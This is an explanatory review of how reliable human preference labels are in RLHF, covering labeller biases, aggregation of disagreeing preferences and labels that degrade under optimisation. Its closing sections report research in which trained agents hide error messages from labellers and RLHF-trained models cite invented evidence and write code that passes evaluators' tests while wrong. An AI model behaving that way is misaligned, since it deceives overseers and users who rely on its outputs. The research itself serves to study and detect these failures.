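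They scored each theory by its average loss on choices not used for fitting. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while total reward gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice a participant actually made. Regret describes people's choices better than total reward does, but it leaves most of the variation in them unexplained.

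When labels were scarce, with roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the total-reward model. With 180 or more, both models did so every time. This comparison favours the total-reward model, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs to help it. Without those pairs, its policy did worse than driving at random.

A developer who assumed that people judge by total reward would count many of these choices as errors, even though the participants were giving sensible answers to a different question. A labeller's choice may also depend on how skilled she thinks the trained system will be. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better route for a skilled driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver.

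*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious.

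Participants who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that, for one participant chosen at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash was more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse.

The evidence has limits. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers kept 46 in each group. They analysed only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary labelling could be larger or smaller.

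Labellers aren't necessarily wrong to let their beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their labels. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When the agent made no random moves, labels based on the belief that it made none led to an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for labels based on the belief that it moved at random half the time. When it did move at random half the time, the accurate belief led to a return of −7.4, and the belief that it made no random moves led to −8.5. Accurate beliefs usually produced the best policy, though not at every level of randomness. The danger for a developer is that one misleading demonstration can shift the beliefs of every labeller who watches it in the same direction.

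### Length and confidence

Labellers' bias towards longer answers is hard to measure, because longer answers are often better. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers people chose were slightly longer on average than those they rejected, and describes the bias as "consistent but modest". This is only a correlation, and part of it may reflect the extra information in longer answers.

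*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test that can separate the two explanations. The researchers padded some answers with filler and cut others short. Someone who simply likes length and someone who judges quality will both prefer the original to the shortened version, but only the first will prefer the padded version to the original.

They applied the test to five AI models acting as judges. Three favoured the padded answers, scoring between 0.24 and 0.44, where zero means no preference. These three also picked the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise quality and still overvalue length. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded answers (−0.12) and picked the complete ones 96% of the time. The same edits would also work for testing human labellers.

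*AudioJudge* (2025) found a similar bias in models that judge spoken replies. When two replies had equal ratings, every model tended to favour the longer one. This hardly affected the ranking of the systems being compared, because the bias mattered mainly in close cases and didn't favour any particular system. The result is less reassuring for reward models, because training can amplify a small bias.

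Reward models also differ in the direction of their length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on choosing between correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. DeBERTa chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy, but only 50% of the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. The gap was largest for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored 81% with concise solutions and 56% with wordy ones. A developer who subtracted points for length without checking the direction of the bias would worsen it in those four models.

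The researchers also tried a correction meant to remove each model's reliance on length. It raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on wordy solutions to 76% and left its accuracy on concise ones about the same. DeBERTa's two figures became nearly equal, but at 47% and 46% they were slightly worse than guessing, so the correction had removed the model's ability to recognise a correct solution along with its bias.

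A correction can also replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with reinforcement learning and subtracted 4 or 8 points from its reward for every hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). The penalty shortened the model's answers, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

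This is only indirect evidence about whether labellers prefer a confident tone. The reward model presumably scored confident answers highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether it learnt to favour them from people.

Reward models are usually tested on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can distinguish a correction that removes a reward model's bias from one that moves it to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward. Two reward models can look identical on those answers and still lead a policy to write quite different new ones. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that the bias was gone. They recommend also examining the answers the trained policy writes, and recording their length, confidence and flattery as well as their correctness.

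### Measuring a bias

To replace the assumption that labellers are unbiased with a more realistic one, a developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the labels. For example, experts could supply pairs of equally good answers that differ in length by 200 words. If labellers pick the longer answer in 73% of 400 such comparisons, the bonus they give for 200 extra words is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0, give or take 0.23. Subtracting this from A's apparent lead of 0.5 over B gives −0.5, so the developer can be fairly confident that B is better.

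The experts may share the bias. Suppose they also overrate long answers, by 0.2 per hundred words. When they call two answers equal and one is 200 words longer, the shorter one will be better by 0.4. Labellers will then seem to add only 0.6 for 200 words, and the corrected lead of B over A will shrink from 0.5 to 0.1. Giving the experts more time doesn't fix this if their bias persists.

Items whose quality doesn't depend on taste are a safer starting point. A developer can take a mathematical solution, check every step, and write concise and wordy versions. To test the effect of a confident tone, she can write the same correct answer in hedged and assertive language, or pair an assertive wrong answer with a hedged right one. Knox and colleagues did something similar by teaching participants the reward before asking for their preferences.

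The bonus that labellers give to longer answers, if measured on mathematics, may not apply to advice about pensions. People may tolerate a long proof but dislike a long letter, or trust a confident answer more when they can't check it. The developer therefore needs some expert-checked items from every kind of task she intends to train on. She also needs a separate set of comparisons for each bias, and will measure only the biases she has thought to look for.

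## One reward function for people who disagree

To measure a bias, a developer needs a right answer to compare the labels with. Many questions don't have a right answer, because people want different things. A reward model gives each response a single score, so anyone who fits the model assumes that every label is a noisy reading of one ranking that everybody shares.

### A majority favourite that comes second

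Suppose a meal-planning assistant can suggest a curry, a roast chicken or plain pasta. Of the labellers, 55% rank the curry first, then the chicken, then the pasta. The other 45% can't stand spicy food and rank the chicken first, then the pasta, then the curry. No labeller makes mistakes, and the developer collects equally many labels for each pair.

| Meal | Wins against curry | Wins against chicken | Wins against pasta | Total | Bradley-Terry score |
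|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Chicken | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| Pasta | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 | 0 |

The curry beats each rival by 55% to 45%, so it is the Condorcet winner, in voting theory's term. But the fitted scores rank the chicken first. If the starting policy suggests both equally often and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the trained policy suggests the chicken about 200 times as often as the curry.

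*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair ranks options by their total wins, or Borda count. When the loss is at its minimum, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also had more actual wins.

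Nobody ranks the chicken last, so it may well be the better choice for a group that has to share one meal. But the developer has unintentionally used Borda's voting rule, which has known weaknesses. The winner depends on which other options are included. If the curry and the chicken are equally common among the sampled answers and pasta makes up less than 10% of them, the curry comes first, although nobody's tastes have changed. Labellers can also gain by lying. If the curry lovers pretended to like chicken least, the chicken's total would fall from 1.45 to 0.90 and the curry would win.

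With other tastes, no single ranking matches every majority preference. Suppose a third of labellers rank the meals curry, chicken, pasta, another third chicken, pasta, curry, and the rest pasta, curry, chicken. Two-thirds then prefer the curry to the chicken, two-thirds the chicken to the pasta, and two-thirds the pasta to the curry. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each labeller's own preferences are consistent.

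To match a two-thirds majority, two Bradley-Terry scores have to differ by log 2, or 0.69. Three such gaps add up to 2.08, but the gaps between scores around any cycle must add up to zero, so no scores can match all three majorities. The best fit gives all three meals the same score and predicts 50% where the true figure is 67%. Training on these scores leaves the policy unchanged, as it would if everyone were indifferent between the meals.

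### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is. In their example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions, and its users label whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the 20% of users who have low incomes value this information at 10, while the rest find it a slight nuisance, worth −1. Mentioning the grant then has a positive average value, 1.2, even though 80% of the labels are against it.

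They also prove that the fitted scores do rank options by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every option. The Pell Grant example breaks the second condition because users differ far more about it than about most other advice.

The fit can rank options differently from their average values even when the majority sides with the average on every pair. Suppose the curry lovers value the curry at 10, the chicken at 1 and the pasta at 0, and the others value the chicken at 2, the pasta at 1 and the curry at 0. The averages are 5.5 for the curry, 1.45 for the chicken and 0.45 for the pasta. In every pair, the majority prefers the meal with the higher average, but the fit puts the chicken first.

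No method can fix this using comparisons alone. If the curry lovers valued the meals at 2, 1 and 0 and the others valued the chicken at 10, the labels would be the same, but the chicken would have the highest average value.

One person's error rates can reveal how strongly she prefers an answer, but anonymous labels pooled from people who disagree don't reveal which answer has the higher average reward. Suppose 80% of people prefer A by a reward difference of 1.95, 20% prefer B by 10, and all follow the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. Then 70% of labels favour A, although B has the higher average reward. The labels would split the same way if everyone preferred A by 0.85. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that nobody can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels, for any formula in which the chance of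 a choice varies continuously with the reward gap.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method tries to detect hidden context without recovering the average exactly. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some labellers love and others hate should get a large s. A cautious developer can then rank answers by the score they exceed 99% of the time. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 scores −6.0 on this measure, below the −0.7 of an answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

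In 2023 they tested the method on a dataset in which labellers had chosen the more helpful answer for half the pairs and the less harmful one for the other half. The reward model had no information about which criterion was used for each pair. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second version of their method, which assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced scores, did so for 32% when it ranked answers by their mean score and 13% when it ranked them cautiously. It picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

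The researchers tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. Shirali and colleagues have since shown that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous labels can reliably estimate how much people's reward gaps vary. The fitted spreads therefore depend partly on the shape the developer assumes for the distribution, which makes them more useful as a warning that something is missing than as a measure of how much people disagree.

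### Aiming for the average reward

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everybody should maximise the average reward, partly because labels don't determine the zero point of anyone's rewards. Adding 5 to all of one person's rewards changes none of her labels. This can change which answer is best for the worst-off person, but not which has the highest average, because every answer's average rises by the same amount. They prove that, under mild conditions, only averages and other fixed weightings always rank answers the same way after such a shift.

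The average still depends on comparing how much different people care about the outcome, which the labels can't show. If one labeller's β is three times another's but she cares no more about the outcome, her fitted rewards will be three times as large, and she will count three times as much in the average.

Shirali and colleagues use summaries of three lengths to show how average reward and Borda count can differ. One type of reader values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type has the reverse preferences, and a third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. If the types are equally common, short and long summaries average 1.33 and medium ones 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons, so they get the highest Bradley-Terry score.

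The reward model scores medium summaries only 0.013 higher than short ones. At λ = 0.1, the trained policy therefore writes a medium summary about 14% more often than a short one, whereas a policy trained on the average reward would write a short one 28 times as often as a medium one. Most of the harm occurs because the reward model doesn't capture that two-thirds of readers care a great deal about length.

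Survey data suggest that the dependence on sampling also appears outside invented examples. Shirali and colleagues grouped respondents by politics and estimated each group's rewards for the answer options to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the winner for 9%. These percentages may not apply to preference labels, because the rewards came from a formula applied to each group's answers and survey options aren't chatbot replies.

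If one person of each type labels every pair, a developer can find the best policy for the average reward by training only on pairs where all the types agree. The chance that everyone picks A is the product of their individual chances of picking A, and likewise for B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log of the ratio between these products is the sum of everyone's reward gaps between A and B, so dividing it by the number of types gives the average gap.

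In the summary example, the three types pick medium over short 73%, 5% and 73% of the time. All three pick medium 2.5% of the time, and all three pick short 6.9% of the time. The log of the ratio between these two rates is −1, and dividing it by three gives the correct average gap, −0.33. But the developer has discarded the 91% of pairs on which the three types didn't all agree.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of labeller, she can't avoid this waste if she trains the policy directly on the labels, as DPO does. Any loss used this way that leads to the right policy given enough data must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. To use all the labels, she has to fit a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and train the policy on the average. This takes more computation and memory, and she has to know which type each labeller belongs to.

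They tried the consensus method on the language model Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium text. Ordinary DPO correctly ordered 67.4% of test pairs by true average reward, and training on consensus labels raised this to 71.7%. For reward models, it raised accuracy from 89.6% to 93.9%. But they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until the types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the labels that the method discards.

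### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the assumption of one shared ranking can be. They use distortion, a measure from voting theory, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method achieves. In their model, each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and labels according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β.

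Suppose β is 5 and a fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one almost cancel out, and a slight change in the size of the minority makes every pair split exactly 50/50. If each person supplies one label, the data can't be used to tell which answer is special. A method that has to choose among many answers will nearly always pick one with an average value of 0.08, even though the special answer averages 0.20.

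Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one label per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many answers. For RLHF without a KL penalty, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
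|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss grows as labellers become more reliable, because their labels then contain less information about how strongly they feel.

Limiting the KL divergence from the starting policy makes RLHF's worst case much worse, because distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one person in a thousand values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B almost always lose to C, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because a few people prefer B. If C appears 2,000 times as often as A or B in the data, B gets a higher score than A, although A's average value is about 100 times as high. This does no harm if the policy can choose C, but if the starting policy almost never writes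 C, the KL limit prevents that and the trained policy moves to B.

This example depends on a huge mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting policy generates. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be exponential when people compare answers from the starting policy, which is closer to usual practice.

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without a limit on KL divergence. It would always suggest the curry in the first meal example, and would suggest each meal a third of the time in the cycle. But it needs an estimate of how often each answer beats each other answer, which can take more labels than fitting a reward model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives a toy example with ten answers in which one shared reward does exist.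 A reward model can estimate an answer's score using labels from all nine comparisons that involve it, while an unrestricted model has to learn each pair from that pair's labels alone.

### Why the method might work anyway

Chatbots trained with a single reward model are nevertheless popular with very different people. To explain this, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Each comparison is then a clear win or loss, and an answer's total wins equal the number of rivals it beats. An answer that beats every other has the highest total, so the reward model ranks it first. If the labels fit a single ranking, the reward model recovers that ranking.

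The theorem is correct, but it refers to a majority of the labels collected, which is one person's opinion when each pair has only one label. Suppose a developer collects one label for each pair of meals, each from a different labeller chosen at random. The curry wins both its comparisons in 30% of such datasets and comes first. The chicken comes first in 45%, and in the other 25% the labels form a cycle and all three meals get the same score. Whenever one meal wins both its comparisons in the data, the reward model ranks it first, but that meal usually isn't the curry, even though most people prefer the curry to each alternative.

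A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If a thousand users ask for dinner ideas in slightly different words, the model pools their labels. The pooled labels again split 55/45, and the learned reward again ranks responses by Borda count.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers who collect several labels per pair replace them with a single label for the majority's choice. The fitted scores then order answers by how many rivals each one beats, which is Copeland's voting rule. This puts the curry first, but it discards the size of each majority and would still leave out the Pell Grant. They describe the success of ordinary RLHF by these standards as "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labels.

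Siththaranjan and colleagues' condition for recovering the average order may be a better explanation. If people differ about as much over one answer as over another, their differences act like ordinary noise and the scores come out in the right order. Roughly equal disagreement seems plausible for explanations of photosynthesis, but much less so for advice about religion or money.

### What the reward model can distinguish

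Theorems about voting usually start from a fixed list of candidates. A reward model has no such list, because it scores an internal representation of each answer and has to give the same score to answers with identical representations. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that its loss above the lowest possible level divides exactly into two parts:

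excess loss = average KL(p ‖ q) + average KL(q ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B)))

Here p is the true share of people who prefer A to B, and q is the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the reward model. The first part measures the detail that the representation loses, and the second measures how far the averages q are from fitting any set of scores. A finer representation shrinks the first part but can increase the second, because the reward model can then distinguish answers whose comparisons form cycles.

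In the cycle of three meals, if the reward model can't distinguish the curry from the pasta, the chicken beats one of them 67% of the time and the other 33%, so q is 50% for every pair. Equal scores fit this perfectly, so the whole excess loss of 0.057 per pair is in the first part. If the reward model can distinguish all three meals, the first part is zero and the second is 0.057.

Dong and colleagues measured both parts on simulated preferences and on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. As they made the representation finer, the first part fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Their theorem alone can't explain that minimum. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a finer representation can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because a reward model can always ignore the extra detail. The total presumably rises beyond the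 intermediate level because the data is limited or the fit is imperfect. The division is still useful to developers because no improvement to the representation will reduce the second part.

### Disagreement or error?

Suppose 70% of labels favour answer A over answer B. Everyone might slightly prefer A and pick it 70% of the time. Or 70% of people might always pick A and the other 30% always pick B. In the first case, A is the better answer for everyone. In the second, a developer who trains the policy to write A gives 30% of her users the answer they like less, and she might do better to have the system ask users what they want.

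Collecting more anonymous labels doesn't help distinguish a population in which each person picks A with 70% probability from one in which 70% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. Both produce 70% of labels for A, and in both, two different people agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The difference appears only when the same person judges the pair twice, since she agrees with herself 58% of the time in the first population and always in the second.

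Most real cases probably fall between these two extremes. If people give the same answer both times in 80% of repeated judgements, one explanation is that 76% of them prefer A, 24% prefer B, and everyone mistakenly picks the response they don't prefer 11% of the time. If 200 people judge the pair twice, the margin of error on the 80% is about six percentage points, which is small enough to rule out both extremes.

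To replace the assumption of one shared ranking with a more realistic one, a developer therefore mainly needs repeated labels from identified people. A code that links each person's labels can identify them without names. The developer should leave time before repeating a question and change the order of the answers, since a labeller who remembers their first choice may repeat it, which would make an error look like a firm opinion.

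Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to correct DPO. The variance between people in how likely they are to pick A is

P(same person picks A twice) − P(picks A)²

This is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0 for the coin and 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 for the camps. From it they estimate V, the variance in people's reward gaps, and then use

P(picks A) ≈ σ(g) + ½ · σ″(g) · V

where g is the average gap and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. Nobody has to label the same pair twice, because they train a network on any two labels from the same person and let it predict what would happen if she repeated a question. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise that the average reward ranked lower, and the corrected version favoured the right answers. The approximation is likely to be worst for sharply opposed camps, where reward gaps are far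 from their average.

Gölz and colleagues note that if one person compared each pair many times, a Bradley-Terry fit would recover her values up to a constant. The distortion would then disappear, provided her mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

### People who disagree with themselves

Even one person's preferences may not fit a single ranking. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first paid $5.00 with a 7 in 24 chance, the second $4.75 with an 8 in 24 chance, and so on down to $4.00 with an 11 in 24 chance. Participants saw the chances as sectors of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay, and they tended to choose the larger prize. But they tended to choose the last gamble over the first, because it was obviously likelier to pay, and this made their preferences circular. Tversky had selected participants who showed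 signs of this pattern in an earlier session, so his experiment is evidence that such cycles happen but not that they are common.

A labeller could do the same with text if she picks the shorter of two answers unless it is noticeably less accurate. Given a series of answers that are each slightly shorter and slightly less accurate than the one before, she will prefer each answer to the previous one but prefer the first answer to the last.

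A person who keeps changing her mind can also appear to have cyclic preferences. Suppose she uses one of the three rankings in the meal cycle at random each time she has to choose. Over many occasions, she will favour each meal over the next in the cycle two-thirds of the time, although her preferences are consistent at every moment. Asking her each question twice distinguishes this from a firm cycle, because her two answers will match only 56% of the time if her ranking keeps changing, but will always match if the cycle is firm.

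Preferences can also depend on how someone asks about them. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people who chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win still put a higher price on the second bet. Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference while answering the question. If so, even a careful labeller's answers could lead to different rewards depending on whether they compared two responses or rated each one separately.

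### Is there a true preference to approximate?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to reward modelling in general. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale, so a reward function may fail to represent even one person's values. On this view, learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For broader tasks, the paper proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

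If they are right, it is unclear what noise and bias mean, since a label can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about. In Norton's terms, the fitted reward would at most describe an idealising system, the person Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", rather than approximate anybody's preferences.

The best reply requires only that a labeller would consistently reach the same judgement of a particular pair if she had more time, heard the relevant arguments and saw the question in another form. She doesn't need a complete set of preferences in advance. If one response moves a meeting to the wrong day, she would surely reach a stable judgement, and a hasty label can be wrong because it can differ from that judgement. But if she is comparing two pieces of advice about whether to take a job abroad or stay near her parents, two equally thoughtful conversations might lead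 her to opposite conclusions, in which case she has no stable judgement for her label to approximate.

On this reply, the existence of a true preference is a domain assumption in Musgrave's sense, and a developer can test where it holds. She can ask the same people about the same pairs in different words, and again after they have read arguments on both sides. If their answers stay the same, she can treat departures from them as errors. If the answers depend on the wording, a reward fitted to them would only reflect how she worded the questions.

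Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept much of this, since they allow reward learning for narrow tasks. Their alternative still needs labels, because someone has to judge whether an answer meets the standard of a good assistant, and the judges will sometimes make mistakes, disagree or share a bias. People may well give more stable answers about an agreed standard than about which reply they prefer. Researchers could test this by asking people each question twice.

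## Labels that become less reliable as training proceeds

Labellers make more mistakes on some answers than on others, and training changes which answers they judge. Training favours answers that labellers rate highly, including those they overrate, so labels can become less reliable even if the labellers do not change.

### Rare mistakes after selection

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers look better than they are, perhaps because they quote a court ruling that doesn't exist. They are worse than all the other answers but beat them in every comparison, and labellers judge everything else correctly. If a developer generates n answers and keeps the one labellers would like best, she avoids an overrated answer only if all n are sound. The chance that she picks an overrated one is

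1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance of picking an overrated answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 256 | 92% |

These labellers are right 98% of the time on random pairs from the starting policy. Their accuracy falls to about 37% when they compare an answer selected as the best of 100 with an ordinary answer.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect. If the overrated answers score 1 point higher than the rest, a policy trained with a KL penalty weight of 0.2 writes them 60% of the time, and one trained with a weight of 0.1 writes them over 99% of the time.

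The result depends on the assumption that overrated answers always win. If one sound answer in a thousand looks even better than the overrated ones, the chance of picking an overrated answer is 57% when choosing from 100 answers and 72% from 256, but only 37% from 1,000 and almost zero from 10,000. The labellers' accuracy on random pairs is about 98% in both cases, so a developer who knows only that figure can't tell whether choosing from more answers will eventually help.

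### Judging from an incomplete log

Labellers may overrate an AI agent's work because they don't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a labeller who sees only a partial record. She values each record by averaging over what might have happened, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. Her choices between records follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to these averages. A reward model trained on her labels in the usual way therefore learns how good the agent's behaviour looks from the record.

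In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The labeller reads only a log. The driver alone is worth 1. If the agent also installs CUDA, the total is 11, but if it tries and fails, the total is −4. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The extra penalty for hiding a failure can vary. Suppose it is 1, so a hidden failure is worth −5, and that half of all attempts succeed.

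When the log shows only the driver, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. If the labeller thinks these are equally likely, she values the log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure she can see.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average value | Average value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
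| Tries to install CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on her labels produces an agent that hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better than the truly best policy and labellers overestimate it by more than they overestimate the best one. In this example, the agent hides errors as long as the labeller gives a hidden failure a probability below 5/6 (about 83%).

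Greater suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose only 10% of attempts to install CUDA succeed, and the labeller is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the labeller values stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the labeller values it correctly. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail over stopping, which might look like a cover-up. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: labellers underestimate the trained policy by less than they would the best policy, but the trained policy's true value is lower.

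The other main example shows a more familiar form of overjustification. An agent installs the NumPy package and produces a long, detailed log that nobody wants to read, because a labeller who saw a short log would doubt that the agent had installed anything.

Lang and colleagues prove that, in their model, a policy that looks best to labellers but isn't must show at least one of these two failures compared with any truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines the record. The result also applies to DPO.

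### When the labeller's view can be modelled

A developer who knows what labellers believe when they read each log can try to correct for it. In the NumPy example this works. Suppose a log that mentions only Python, which the agent installs first, looks worth 1.5 to the labeller. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent also installed NumPy without reporting it, and a 90% chance that it stopped. Other logs, which she reads correctly, show that stopping is worth 1. The value x of the unreported installation must then satisfy

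0.1x + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5

so x = 6, and the developer can reward the agent correctly.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the labeller thinks the two cases are equally likely, the developer can infer only their average value, 11, from her labels, even with exact knowledge of her beliefs. Both cases could be worth 11, or the one with suppressed errors could be worth 21 and the other 1. Training with a reward model that learned the second pair of values would encourage the agent to hide errors.

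In 2024, Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these examples with a simulated labeller. Ordinary training failed in all four, while training that accounted for the labeller's view found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the labels didn't determine the reward. They also prove that when the labels do determine the reward, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

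In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a labeller's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid, simple or insecure, because nobody could write down her beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a large software project. Her rating is the sum of the values of the features she thinks are present.

Suppose the labeller never notices a security flaw. Her ratings then contain no information about how much she dislikes flaws, and they are compatible with a reward that favours insecure code. Now suppose she rates one program with an obvious flaw at −3 and an otherwise identical program without it at 2. The flaw must be worth −5 to her. If the developer can detect flaws that the labeller missed, the developer can subtract 5 for each one.

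The labeller can misjudge some outputs, as long as she notices each kind of problem at least sometimes and the developer knows when she noticed it. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model's internal representations to identify the features that are really present. They suggest identifying the features the labeller perceives by prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They haven't tested the idea, and they note that a model can imitate a person's answers without representing that person's beliefs internally.

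Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that belief models specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks. This objection applies more to the installation examples than to Lang and Forré's proposal, which is meant to avoid specifying beliefs by hand.

### People's error rates before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether people became worse at judging a language model's outputs after RLHF. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a seven-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote short programs.

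The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced an output. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected judgements of outputs produced before and after training.

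They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model learnt from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one learnt from general chatbot preferences. For programming they didn't have enough human labels, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They had noticed that people checking programs also relied on a few simple tests.

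| Reward used in training | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised people's approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that with general preferences, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. The last column of the table includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

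An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. If evaluators erred independently and every question were equally hard, a majority vote of five would be wrong 37% of the time before training and 66% after.

Training had changed the outputs. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and cited invented evidence that people found more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators hadn't become careless. Readers used the full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

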